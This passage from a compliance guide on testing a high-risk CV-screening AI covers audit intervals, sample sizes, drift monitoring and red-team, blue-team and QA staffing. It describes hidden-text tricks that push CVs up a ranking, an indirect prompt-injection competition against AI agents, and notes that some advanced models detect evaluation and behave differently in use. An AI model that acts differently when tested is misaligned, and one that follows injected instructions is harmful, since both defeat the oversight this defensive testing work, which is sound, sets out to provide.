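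A usable plan lets an outsider tell whether a change falls within it. The CV company might plan to retrain the same type of model every quarter, using applications from the same occupations and countries. It would release each new version only if that version met the original accuracy limits on fresh data and passed the robustness and hidden-text tests, and it would keep the previous version ready in case of trouble. Using a new type of model, adding an occupation or analysing video interviews would fall outside the plan.

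The company should compare each new version with the one it originally assessed as well as with its predecessor, because small changes can add up. If each quarterly version changes 2% of decisions compared with the one before, then after eight quarters the system could differ from the original on as many as 16% of applications.

### New York's yearly audit

New York City sets a fixed interval for checking automated employment decision tools. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers and agencies must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

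The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. In the earlier example, the screener shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women, so the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a poor result. It doesn't require results by age or disability, so a tool could go through the audit every year and still mark down older applicants. The interval binds the employer that uses the tool, whereas Article 17 binds the provider.

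Few employers appear to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not use such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

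The New York State Comptroller's audit of the law's enforcement, published in December 2025, was more critical of the city. The department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Enforcement depends on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

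Neither study measured whether a yearly audit finds bias in time, so they don't show that yearly intervals fail. The failures they describe concern the scope of the law and its enforcement. The New York experience does show that writing an interval into a statute doesn't by itself ensure that tests are done. The Comptroller's auditors could find likely violations from the outside mainly because employers have to publish. Article 17 imposes no such duty, so a rejected applicant in Madrid can't check whether the CV company performed its tests, and a supervisor has to ask for the records.

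### Annual review in US banks

American bank supervisors were more flexible about the statistical models that banks use for lending, pricing and risk. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, which advised banks to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted".

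Each year, the bank had to determine whether the model was working as intended and whether its existing validation was still sufficient. It could conclude that the last full validation stood, without repeating it, or that the model needed more work. The guidance set a fixed interval only for this yearly review. It also called for validation of material changes and for monitoring between reviews, at a frequency suited to the nature of the model, the available data and the size of the risk.

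Banks and examiners often treated the annual review as an annual revalidation, which was expensive for small banks with simple models. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require annual model validation and that they could set the frequency based on their risks and the complexity of their models. Because supervisors have loosened their approach since 2011, the old wording is more useful to the CV company as a drafting template than as a statement of what any bank must do today.

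The distinction between review and revalidation is worth copying. A yearly review requires the company to check whether its last validation still holds, and may take two people one day, whereas a full validation with new data and ten recruiters takes weeks.

### Who should set the interval

The case for leaving the frequency to providers rests on these premises:

1. High-risk systems differ greatly in how fast they and their surroundings change.
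2. The right interval depends on that speed, among other things.
3. The provider knows its own system better than a legislator does.

Lift doors work much the same way from one year to the next, while job advertisements can change in a season. This difference is an argument against a single interval for all systems, but not against setting intervals in law. A legislator could set different intervals for lifts and recruitment, or a maximum interval that every provider may shorten.

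How often a system should be checked depends on how fast it changes, how much harm an undetected fault could do, and how many people the fault could affect before the next check. A slow-changing system that decides who gets an intensive-care bed may need more frequent checks than a fast-changing one that sorts internal job postings. Providers can weigh these factors as well as anyone, but the people who bear the harm might weigh them differently.

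The claim about knowledge is the weakest of the three. A provider knows when it changes its own software, but it knows much less about its customers' vacancies and applicants, and at release it has no history of the system in use. Even a good history can mislead, as the study by Vela and colleagues showed. The provider's knowledge is a good reason to let it propose an interval, but not to exempt that interval from question.

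The opposing case, for fixed intervals, starts from incentives:

1. A provider saves money by testing less, while other people bear much of the harm.
2. A provider that is free to choose will therefore tend to test too seldom.
3. An auditor needs a yardstick that the provider did not write.

One objection to the first premise is that a provider also loses by selling a faulty product. Customers leave, authorities can impose fines and injured people may sue. These pressures work reasonably well where failures are visible, as when lift doors close on people, but badly in recruitment, where most wrong rejections stay hidden.

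Without a legally fixed interval, some providers will still test often because their customers demand it or because their engineers take pride in the product. A fixed interval may even lead these companies to test less, if managers start to treat the legal minimum as the normal amount. Fixing the date of a test by statute also doesn't guarantee its quality. A provider could satisfy a yearly rule by testing its system on 20 easy applications.

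An auditor can already establish whether a provider repeated its checks as often as it said in writing that it would, but not whether that frequency was adequate. An externally set frequency would help the auditor judge this, and so would a written justification that the auditor can test against data. For instance, the auditor could ask how many wrong decisions the provider would expect between two checks if the error rate doubled.

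On balance, the argument from incentives is stronger for systems like the CV screener, whose failures are mostly invisible, and it supports a maximum interval between checks more than a uniform one. If providers had to check at least once a year, and sooner after changes or bad results, they would keep nearly all the flexibility they can reasonably claim. The Act doesn't impose this yearly limit, but a provider can adopt it voluntarily.

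### A schedule for the CV screener

The following schedule allows the CV company at most a year between checks. The company must test before release, but it chose the intervals in the schedule. Each row has a condition that an auditor can check from dates and version numbers without understanding the model.

| Check | When due | Reason for the timing | Missed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications by occupation, length, language and file type | Software calculates nightly; the test lead reads the figures every Monday | Needs no outcomes, so results are quick | A week has no dated entry |
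| Re-check of 200 random decisions | By the 10th of each month, for the previous month | Employers export their data monthly | No result exists on the 10th |
| Automated accuracy, rewording, career-break and hidden-text tests | Before every release, however small | Any change can break something | A version in use has no earlier test record |
| Retraining under the change plan, with fresh test data | Every quarter | Brings in about 6,000 new applications | Two retraining dates are more than 100 days apart |
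| Attempted break-in | Every six months, and after changes to login or file upload | Attackers' methods change even if the product doesn't | More than six months pass, or such a change has no test |
| Recruiter exercise with 40 planted mistakes | Every year, and after changes to the ranking screen | Recruiters' habits change slowly | More than 12 months pass, or such a change has no exercise |
| Review of the risks, the last full validation and this schedule | Every year | Outer limit for everything that no trigger has caught | More than 12 months pass |

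Some results require an extra check before the next date in the calendar:

- If reviewers find more than 16 errors in the monthly 200, they re-check another 500 decisions within ten working days.
- If an occupation's share of applications doubles, they re-check 100 applications from that occupation within ten working days.
- If three employers report the same kind of wrong rejection within a month, the test lead examines the cases within five working days.
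- If the supplier of a rented model changes it, the company runs the automated tests before using the new version, or on the day it discovers the change.
- If a planned release falls outside the change plan, management records before the release whether it is a substantial modification. If it is, a new conformity assessment comes first.

The schedule is affordable for a company of twelve. The monthly re-checks cover 2,400 decisions a year, which takes 200 hours at five minutes each. The automated tests cost little once written. The recruiter exercise costs the most per day, so it is repeated least often.

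The company also needs a rule for changing the schedule. Otherwise, if it discovered on 9 July that nobody had done the June re-check, it could excuse the lapse by making the check quarterly. A simple rule is that a longer interval takes effect only after the next check on the old timetable, and only once management has written down the reason and the likely effect on applicants. A shorter interval can start at once. The draft standard supports such a rule in general terms, since it requires providers to plan changes to their quality management processes and evaluate the impact on each system.

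Suppose an auditor visits in early 2029, asks for the records of 2028 and finds 11 monthly re-checks instead of 12, because both reviewers were on holiday in August. The company has to record this as a failure to follow its own procedures, even though the screener worked perfectly that month. The auditor will probably regard the matter as minor if the company noticed the gap in September, re-checked the August decisions and trained a third reviewer. If five months were missing with no explanation, the auditor would have good reason to doubt that the company kept to any testing frequency, whatever its procedures said.

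## Calculating sample sizes and test intervals

The intervals in that schedule are judgements, and there is no official formula for setting them. In 2025 the US standards institute NIST held three workshops on monitoring with government and outside experts. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists how often to monitor as an open question. But a provider can calculate how much a check can reveal, how many people a fault would affect before the next check, and how often the checks would raise false alarms. These calculations give an auditor specific assumptions to challenge.

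### What a clean result proves

The CV company's release test includes 50 CVs with hidden text, none of which may rise in the ranking. A clean result doesn't prove that the trick never works. Let p be the chance that an altered CV rises and n the number of tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

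(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Fifty tests without a failure therefore give an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate, and 300 give a limit of about 1%.

Drug safety specialists use this "rule of three" when a suspected side effect hasn't appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 altered CVs describe applicants over 55, the bound for that group is about 10%. The count also has to come from a check that could have detected a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drugs reported as safe. If the testers look only at the top ten places, they will record no failure when a CV climbs from 80th to 40th.

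The usual error bar, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n), is useless when a test finds no errors, because its width is then zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed by simulation that it is also too narrow in small samples. With 100 test questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software provides, or a simple Bayesian one. For 10 errors in 200 re-checks, the Wilson interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. So even when a month's re-checks find exactly the expected number of errors, the system's true error rate could be much higher than the company declares.

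### When tests are not independent

Suppose the company makes its 300 altered CVs by pasting ten hidden sentences into 30 CVs each. CVs with the same sentence will mostly rise or stay put together, so the 300 tests contain much less information than 300 separate tricks would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tests from each source, in this case 30, and ρ (rho) measures how similar results from the same source are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative.

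Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this formula on a small language model that solves school maths problems. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The median estimate of ρ was 0.74. At that value, the company's 300 tests provide about as much information as 13 independent tests, and if the system passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 20%.

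The company can't simply use this ρ for its own tests. For programming tasks from the same software project, Qiu found a typical value of under 0.04. At 0.04, 200 re-checks taken from ten vacancies would give about as much information as 114 taken at random. This simple form of the formula also underestimated the spread of the maths scores by 13% to 21%, because it leaves out details of how the test set was drawn. It is still good enough to show that 300 tests built from ten tricks give less information than tests of 300 different tricks. The remedy is to vary the source before adding more copies.

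### How many cases a check needs

After release, the company wants to notice if the error rate rises from the declared 5% to, say, 8%. The handbook page NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the formula for the number of labelled cases, n, meaning decisions that a reviewer has marked right or wrong:

n = ((z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ)²

- p₀ is the declared error rate, 0.05, and p₁ is the worse rate to be noticed, 0.08.
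- δ is the difference between them, 0.03.
- z₁ is 1.645, which corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test is one-sided because only a rise matters.
- z₂ is 0.842, which corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real.

The numerator is 1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.271, or about 0.587. Dividing by 0.03 and squaring gives 383 cases. NIST also mentions a correction that adds 1/δ, which brings the total to 416.

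At 200 re-checks a month, 383 cases take about two months. The supply of checked cases therefore limits the frequency. The company can run the calculation every night if it likes, but it won't have new evidence about accuracy any faster. The size of the rise matters even more:

| Rise from 5% to | Labelled cases needed | Time at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,118 | 16 months |
| 7% | 822 | 4 months |
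| 8% | 383 | 2 months |
| 10% | 150 | 3 weeks |

Under the company's schedule, finding more than 16 errors in a month's sample of 200 decisions triggers an alarm. If the error rate rises to 8%, this rule has only a 43% chance of detecting the rise in any one month. To raise that chance to 80%, reviewers would have to re-check nearly twice as many decisions, which would take 32 hours a month instead of 17.

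If the company splits the results by group, each group needs its own 383 cases. Two sexes and three age bands make six groups and 2,298 cases, which is almost a year of re-checks even if the company samples each group equally. If it samples at random, a group that sends 10% of applications gets 20 re-checks a month and needs 19 months. Comparing two groups directly, to detect error rates of 5% in one and 8% in the other, takes about 834 cases in each because both rates are uncertain. A company that promises to check all six groups every quarter with 600 re-checks would miss a rise to 8% in any one group more often than not.

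Very small groups may be impossible to assess. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes a "no-power" zone in which no disparity, however large, would be statistically significant. Even outside that zone, a system that rejects 30% of all applicants would have to reject at least six members of a group of ten before the test detected discrimination. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and about 95% when it had 120. The paper advises treating a group without a significant result as unresolved. "Unresolved" is also the right word for the company's records, because "no bias found" implies that the test could have detected bias.

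Other signals can help testers decide how to use a limited number of re-checks. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that looks for disagreement between models and works without knowing the correct answers, though its detection rates varied noticeably between runs.

### The cost of waiting

A fault does harm until somebody notices it. The simplest estimate is:

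extra wrong decisions = volume × rise in error × delay

With 2,000 applications a month and a rise of 0.03, the screener makes 60 extra wrong decisions a month.

| Time between checks | Extra wrong decisions if the fault starts just after a check | Average over all possible starting dates |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 60 | 30 |
| Quarter | 180 | 90 |
| Year | 720 | 360 |

These figures assume that every check detects the fault immediately. In practice, the company finishes each month's re-check by the 10th of the next month, which can add as many as 20 wrong decisions. A single month's sample will also often miss the rise.

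*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) addresses a similar problem by weighing the cost of retraining against the cost of mistakes. Applied to the CV company's checks, this approach would give too long an interval, because mistakes mostly harm applicants rather than the company. The company should instead state how many extra wrong decisions it will tolerate and derive the interval from that number. If the limit is 100, a yearly check is indefensible, and a quarterly one stays within the limit only on average.

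Pooling several months gives a larger sample but can hide a recent change. Suppose the company tests once a quarter on 600 pooled re-checks and raises an alarm at 40 errors, which keeps the risk of a false alarm just under 5%. If the error rate was 8% throughout the quarter, the chance of an alarm is about 90%. If the rate rose from 5% to 8% on 1 March, the January and February decisions bring the expected pooled rate down to 6%, and the chance of an alarm drops to about 27%. In a yearly pool, the same rise at the start of December would give an expected rate of only 5.25%. The company should therefore keep the monthly counts separate, even if it also adds them up.

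### The cost of looking often

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed and each monthly test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve months is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With five such tests a month, for example one for each of two sexes and three age bands, the chance would be about 95% if the tests were independent.

The problem is worse for automatic checks on inputs. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors daily for 30 days on data that had not drifted. One of them, the population stability index, compares the share of cases in each of ten bands with a reference. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. The CV company receives about 67 applications a day, so it should calculate this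 index each night on the past week's applications rather than the past day's.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, called the Bonferroni correction. For twelve monthly tests, the limit per test becomes 0.42%, and the company would raise an alarm only at 20 or more errors in 200. Singh reports that the correction reduces false alarms but misses more real drift. It does miss more drift, but Singh's experiment is weak evidence that it reduces false alarms, since the detailed false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction.

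A control chart, a method long used in factories, gives the same limit for the screener. The company plots the number of errors each month against the expected 10 and investigates any count more than three standard deviations above it, which means 20 or more. The chart detects sudden jumps well but is poor at detecting small, lasting rises.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at detecting small rises because it remembers earlier months. *Standardization of case definition and development of early-warning model* gives the general formula, for outbreaks of respiratory infection. For the screener, let X be the month's errors and C the running total, which starts at 0:

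new C = the larger of 0 and (old C + X − 13)

The 13 is halfway between the 10 errors expected at a 5% rate and the 16 expected at 8%. The company raises an alarm when C reaches 8. If four months have 15, 16, 15 and 16 errors, C rises to 2, 5, 7 and 10. The alarm comes in the fourth month, although no month exceeded the limit of 16.

The following table compares these rules, assuming 200 random re-checks a month and an error rate that jumps from 5% to 8% at the start of a month.

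| Alarm when | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average time to notice the rise | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more errors in a month (close to a 5% test) | 42% | 1.9 months | 110 |
| 17 or more errors (the company's rule) | 25% | 2.3 months | 140 |
| 20 or more errors (control chart) | 3% | 5.6 months | 340 |
| C reaches 8 (CUSUM) | 4% | 3.3 months | 200 |

The company's rule is defensible because an alarm at first triggers only a re-check of another 500 decisions, which takes about 42 hours of work. If an alarm automatically switched off the ranking for every customer, a 25% chance of a false alarm each year would be too high, and the CUSUM would be the better choice.

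Choosing a threshold for clinical models involves the same compromise. *KAISEN* (2026) injected a shift into 48 simulated runs and tested several CUSUM thresholds. The lowest threshold detected the shift in 41 runs but produced 59 false alarms. Doubling it reduced false alarms to 11 and detections to 38, and increased the median delay from zero to two monitoring periods.

A control chart also needs a baseline set with the same care as the later checks. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* describes a chart that a radiotherapy department set up, with the AI Act in mind, for software that outlines organs on scans. Staff corrected the outlines somewhat less in routine use than during commissioning, though the difference was not statistically significant. They may have come to rely on the software, but more likely they took extra care while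 setting the baseline. The CV company could make the same mistake if its best reviewer sets the 5% baseline and busy colleagues do the monthly re-checks.

### Sequential tests

Sequential tests allow the company to check the results after every re-checked decision without increasing the total risk of a false alarm. One version keeps a score that starts at 1. Each wrong decision multiplies it by 0.08/0.05, or 1.6, and each correct one by 0.92/0.95, or about 0.968. If the true error rate is 5%, the score stays level on average, because 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × (0.92/0.95) = 1. A score that starts at 1, can't be negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Setting the alarm at 20 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% over the product's whole life.

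A month with 16 errors in 200 multiplies the score by about 5, so two such months at the start raise it to about 25 and trigger the alarm. But a normal month with 10 errors divides the score by about 4. After a year of normal months the score is almost zero, so a real fault would take a very long time to trigger the alarm. Designers solve this by combining scores that start on different dates.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on 10,000 simulated data streams. The monitor raised false alarms in 3.8% of them, within its 5% limit, while four of seven standard detectors did so in over 90% at their default settings. ADWIN, an older detector, had a false alarm rate of only 0.9% and detected an abrupt change after 27 observations, compared with 77 for Farran's monitor, but it offers no guarantee over an unlimited period. When drift started in a small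 part of the data and spread, Farran's monitor needed about 1,900 observations on average to detect it, which would take more than nine months at 200 re-checks a month.

In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) applied sequential monitoring to models that predict which American mortgages will be repaid early. Simulations in which the relation between scores and repayments never changed reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in the AUROC of a regularly retrained model, with large uncertainty (57% to 100%). Most of the monthly variation in AUROC could therefore come from chance and from changes in the loans and the number of repayments. This is a good reason not to retrain a CV screener on the basis of one bad month.

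The guarantee depends on assumptions that real data may break. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) applied a related monitor to forecasting models on five real data streams and traced its persistent alarms to the data, not to how the monitor was built. That monitor's mathematics assumes, roughly, that the order of observations carries no information. Applications for one vacancy arrive together and resemble each other, which may break this assumption, so the company should first run any such monitor on a past period it knows was stable and count the alarms.

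Few providers calculate sample sizes and test intervals. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US drug regulator had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper calls for methods with explicit error rates, which would be reasonable to demand for a CV screener too.

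### How test sets wear out

A test set becomes less reliable each time the team uses its results to choose or correct a version. Suppose the CV company tries 20 versions that all have a true error rate of 5%, and tests each on the same 500 applications. If the versions make their mistakes on different applications, the best one will show an error rate of about 3.2% by chance. On 3,000 applications it would show about 4.3%, so reusing a larger set distorts the results less. Real versions share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

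Small differences between versions deserve little weight. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, re-analysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Keeping the test data secret prevents developers from training on the answers. In July 2026 NIST launched an evaluation programme whose test data model developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers still learn a little about the test set from every score, but the CV company can limit what its developers learn by giving them only a pass or a fail, recording each use, and replacing part of the set every quarter with some of the 600 newly re-checked decisions.

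Attack tests lose their value as evidence fastest. Once developers have blocked the 50 hidden sentences in the release test, rerunning it can still catch a fault that returns, but a run with no failures no longer supports the 3/n bound for hidden text in general.

A baseline can also become outdated when the model changes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes an experiment in which a smaller language model replaced a larger one, with a target miss rate of 10%. The miss rate was 9.9% when the researchers set the new model's threshold on fresh data, and up to 16.4% when they reused the old model's scores. The company should likewise restart its charts and recalculate its limits when it changes the model.

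### Rare harms and deliberate attackers

Sampling can't provide useful evidence about very rare events. Suppose the screener reveals one applicant's health information to another employer once in 100,000 decisions. To bound the rate at that level, the company would need 300,000 tests without a leak, which is more than twelve years of applications or 125 years of monthly re-checks. The formula for the harm from waiting doesn't help either, since it counts a leaked medical history and a misranked clerk as one wrong decision each. The company has to prevent such harms through design, for example by never giving the ranking software access to health data, and examine the system to confirm that the design is in place.

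Attackers also break the assumptions, because they don't choose their inputs at random. If a trick works 1% of the time, someone who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then reuse and share the CV that worked, and the system may fail on that CV almost every time. Estimating how many weaknesses the testers have missed takes different methods. Rao and colleagues add that some advanced AI models can detect that they are being evaluated, so their test results may not represent how they behave in use.

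A low average failure rate therefore doesn't justify leaving a known attack unfixed. If one hidden sentence reliably moves a CV to the top of the ranking, the company should fix that weakness before the next release, even if the other 299 tests found no failures.

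## Red teams, blue teams and quality assurance groups

The CV-screening company can calculate how many decisions to check, but it also has to decide who should check them. In its quality management guide, AESIA gives one team the whole job, from running the tests to validating the results. Depending on the provider's size, this can be a small red/blue team or a large quality assurance (QA) group.

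The guide also proposes who should be responsible for each element of Article 17. It suggests a member of the red/blue or QA team for point (d), a QA team member for monitoring after release, and a quality manager for reporting serious incidents. These duties should appear in job descriptions where appropriate, and an inspector could then check them there.

Red/blue teams and QA groups do different work, so providers should choose between them carefully. Elsewhere, the guide lists red/blue exercises only as a cybersecurity measure, alongside code scans and penetration tests. For accuracy, AESIA relies on automated tests against set metrics. A small provider whose only testers were a red/blue team could therefore have nobody measuring its system's error rate. Small providers can reasonably assign fewer people to each job, but they should still cover every job.

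### What small providers may simplify

Article 17(2) scales the quality management system to the provider's size without reducing the rigour that compliance needs. The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union applies this scaling "in particular" to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff, and to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both categories also have financial limits.

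The simplified route in Article 63 was originally only for microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, so the CV company, with twelve, would not have qualified. The Omnibus opened the route to all SMEs without partner or linked enterprises. If a large recruitment group bought 30% of the company, the group would normally become a partner enterprise, and the company would lose access to the simplified route even if its headcount stayed the same.

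Small mid-caps are not eligible for this route. The adopted Article 63 mentions only SMEs, although the European Commission's memorandum to its original proposal listed guidelines on simplified elements for both SMEs and small mid-caps. Article 63 also sets no deadline for the guidelines. Until they appear, a small provider can't know whether it may simplify point (d), so it should plan to comply with that point in full.

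Neither article relaxes the requirements for the AI system itself. Article 63 allows simplification only "without affecting the level of protection", and its second paragraph, which the Omnibus did not change, keeps the Act's other obligations in force, including those on risk management, accuracy and monitoring. A small provider also has to check as many decisions as a large one, about 383, to notice a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%.

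The CV company can reasonably simplify its organisation. Its test procedure might be four pages long instead of sixty, one person can hold several roles, and a short meeting can replace a committee. AESIA accepts, for example, that in an SME the manager of the AI system may be responsible for both data and risk management.

### How a red team works

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, and by October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how it works. The CV company could follow a similar procedure on a smaller scale:

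1. **Scope.** The testers list the harms that matter and work backwards to how they might happen. For the screener, one employer might see another's applicants, or a good applicant might be rejected for a reason unrelated to the job. The plan fixes the version, the time available and what the testers may not touch.
2. **Attack.** They try to cause these harms in the complete product, including the software around the model. They also imitate honest users, such as an academic with a nine-page CV.
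3. **Log.** They record every attempt, whether or not it succeeds.
4. **Severity.** They rate each failure by the harm it could do, the number of people it could affect and how easily someone could repeat it.
5. **Report.** The leader signs a list of the failures, together with the parts of the scope that the team didn't reach.

Testing the complete product matters because many weaknesses have little to do with AI. In one of Microsoft's cases, an outdated component in a video-processing service could have given an attacker access to internal resources. A team that tested only the model would have missed this weakness. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

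It is also sensible for red teams to consider honest users. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works hard to get it. For example, if a CV screener reads only the first three pages, an academic with a longer CV has done nothing wrong and will probably never find out.

### How a blue team works

Suppose a red-team member at the CV company opens another employer's shortlist at 10:00, without warning the blue team. The access monitor raises an alert at 15:30, so detection takes five and a half hours. At 16:00 the blue team switches off shared links for all customers and saves the logs, then checks whether any real customer has used the same weakness.

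The team finds the cause the next morning and corrects it. The red-team member then repeats the original attempt and several variations, and signs the retest if every attempt fails. Whoever wrote the repair shouldn't sign the retest, because that person would probably test only the case they had in mind. The signed result covers the detection time, the containment time, the cause and the retest.

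One round of attack and repair may not be enough, since a repair can create a new weakness. Microsoft's red team used repeated rounds on the company's Phi-3 language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that "purple teaming", in which attack and defence teams work together continuously, may increase the resources an attacker needs more than a single round does. They base this on experience and don't report a comparison of the two approaches.

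### How a QA group works

A QA group starts from the written requirements and gives each at least one test case, with an input, an expected result and an acceptance threshold. If the CV company has test cases for 36 of its 40 requirements, its requirement coverage is 90%, and the group either writes tests for the other four or records why it can't.

The group should count input coverage separately. Twelve occupations, four languages and three file types make 144 combinations, so a test set that includes 60 of them covers 42%. The group doesn't have to test every combination, but it should know which ones it has left out and test those with the greatest potential for harm first.

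Before each release, the group reruns its existing tests, called regression tests, to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. When the red team finds a failure, the group adds a regression test for it so that the fault can't return unnoticed. Finally, the test lead signs a result for each requirement on a named version of the system.

| Team | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
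|---|---|---|
| Red team | Failures that nobody thought to write a requirement for | A small rise in the average error rate; anything that takes longer than the exercise |
| Blue team | Gaps in alerts, logs and repairs | Harm that triggers no alert, such as a wrong rejection |
| QA group | Broken requirements, faults that return, changes in error rates | Needs that the requirements leave out, such as those of care-home applicants |

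### Why a red team's success rate is not an error rate

Suppose two employees of the CV company make 300 red-team attempts in two days, and 24 of the attempts reveal failures, each with a different cause. This 8% failure rate is not comparable to the declared error rate of 5%, because the 5% describes ordinary applications, while the testers chose attempts that they expected to cause failures. Less imaginative testers might have found failures in only 2% of their attempts on the same system.

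The reported success rate also depends on how testers count. A trick that works on 2% of tries has a success rate of about 45% if each tester tries it 30 times and counts the whole set as a success when any try works.

In a large public competition, participants tried to get AI agents to follow malicious instructions hidden in material the agents were processing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. Because participants could make several attempts before submitting one, the success rate was 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of chats. Neither figure is the chance that an agent fails in ordinary use.

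*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things. The paper gives the example of a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a mismatch that a larger sample can't fix.

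They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The underlying quantities must be comparable, which requires defining the attacks, the circumstances and what counts as success. The tests must also measure those quantities validly, and this can fail if, for example, the person or program judging success makes mistakes.

The same caution applies to one company's results over time. If the red team finds 24 failures in March and 12 in September, the screener may have improved, or the September testers may have been tired. The company has to repeat the same attempts, the same number of times, with the same definition of success, to measure progress. It also needs a random sample of real applications to measure the error rate, which is a job for QA.

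Red-team results are still valuable, because a single reproducible failure proves that the system can fail in that way. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024), a review of industry cases and research, describes the practice as useful but warns that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

### Two ways to staff the work

Suppose the CV company consists of a managing director, a product manager, five developers, a test lead, two customer-support staff and two salespeople. The table compares its arrangements with those of an imaginary provider with 3,000 staff and ten high-risk systems. The numbers are illustrative.

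| Work | CV company | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| QA | The test lead, full time; the support staff do the monthly re-checks | Two testers for each system, plus three statisticians whom all the systems share |
| Red team | The test lead and one of the support staff, two days every six months; two outside testers work separately on the same days | Six full-time testers, joined by a recruiter, doctor or teacher, depending on the system |
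| Blue team | Two developers on call | Eight people monitor all systems; each product's engineers make the repairs |
| Signature on test results | Test lead | Head of QA |
| Decision to release | Managing director | Product director, after reading the QA and red-team reports |
| Cover for absences | The product manager knows how to do re-checks | A second trained person for every role |

The CV company can afford this. The re-checks take about 25 working days a year, shared between two people. The red-team exercises take eight more days of staff time and eight days of paid outside help. The test lead's salary is the main cost, but a company with five developers would probably want a tester anyway.

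The main weakness of this arrangement is that the same test lead works on both the QA tests and the red team. If the test lead never thinks of applicants with foreign qualifications, both kinds of test will omit them. The outside testers are there partly to catch such omissions, so the company should let them explore the system before showing them its own test cases.

In the large provider, findings are more likely to get lost between departments. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves the product teams, which have the resources, to deal with them. This lets the testers concentrate on testing, but each finding needs a named person and a deadline on the product side, or nobody may act on it. The large provider also has to ration its specialists' time. If an exercise takes three people three weeks, six testers can run about 30 a year, or three for each system.

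### Whether more testers find more failures

The classic model comes from tests of user interfaces. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analysed 11 studies in which users tried out a product or specialists inspected it. They found that this formula fitted the results well:

found = N × (1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

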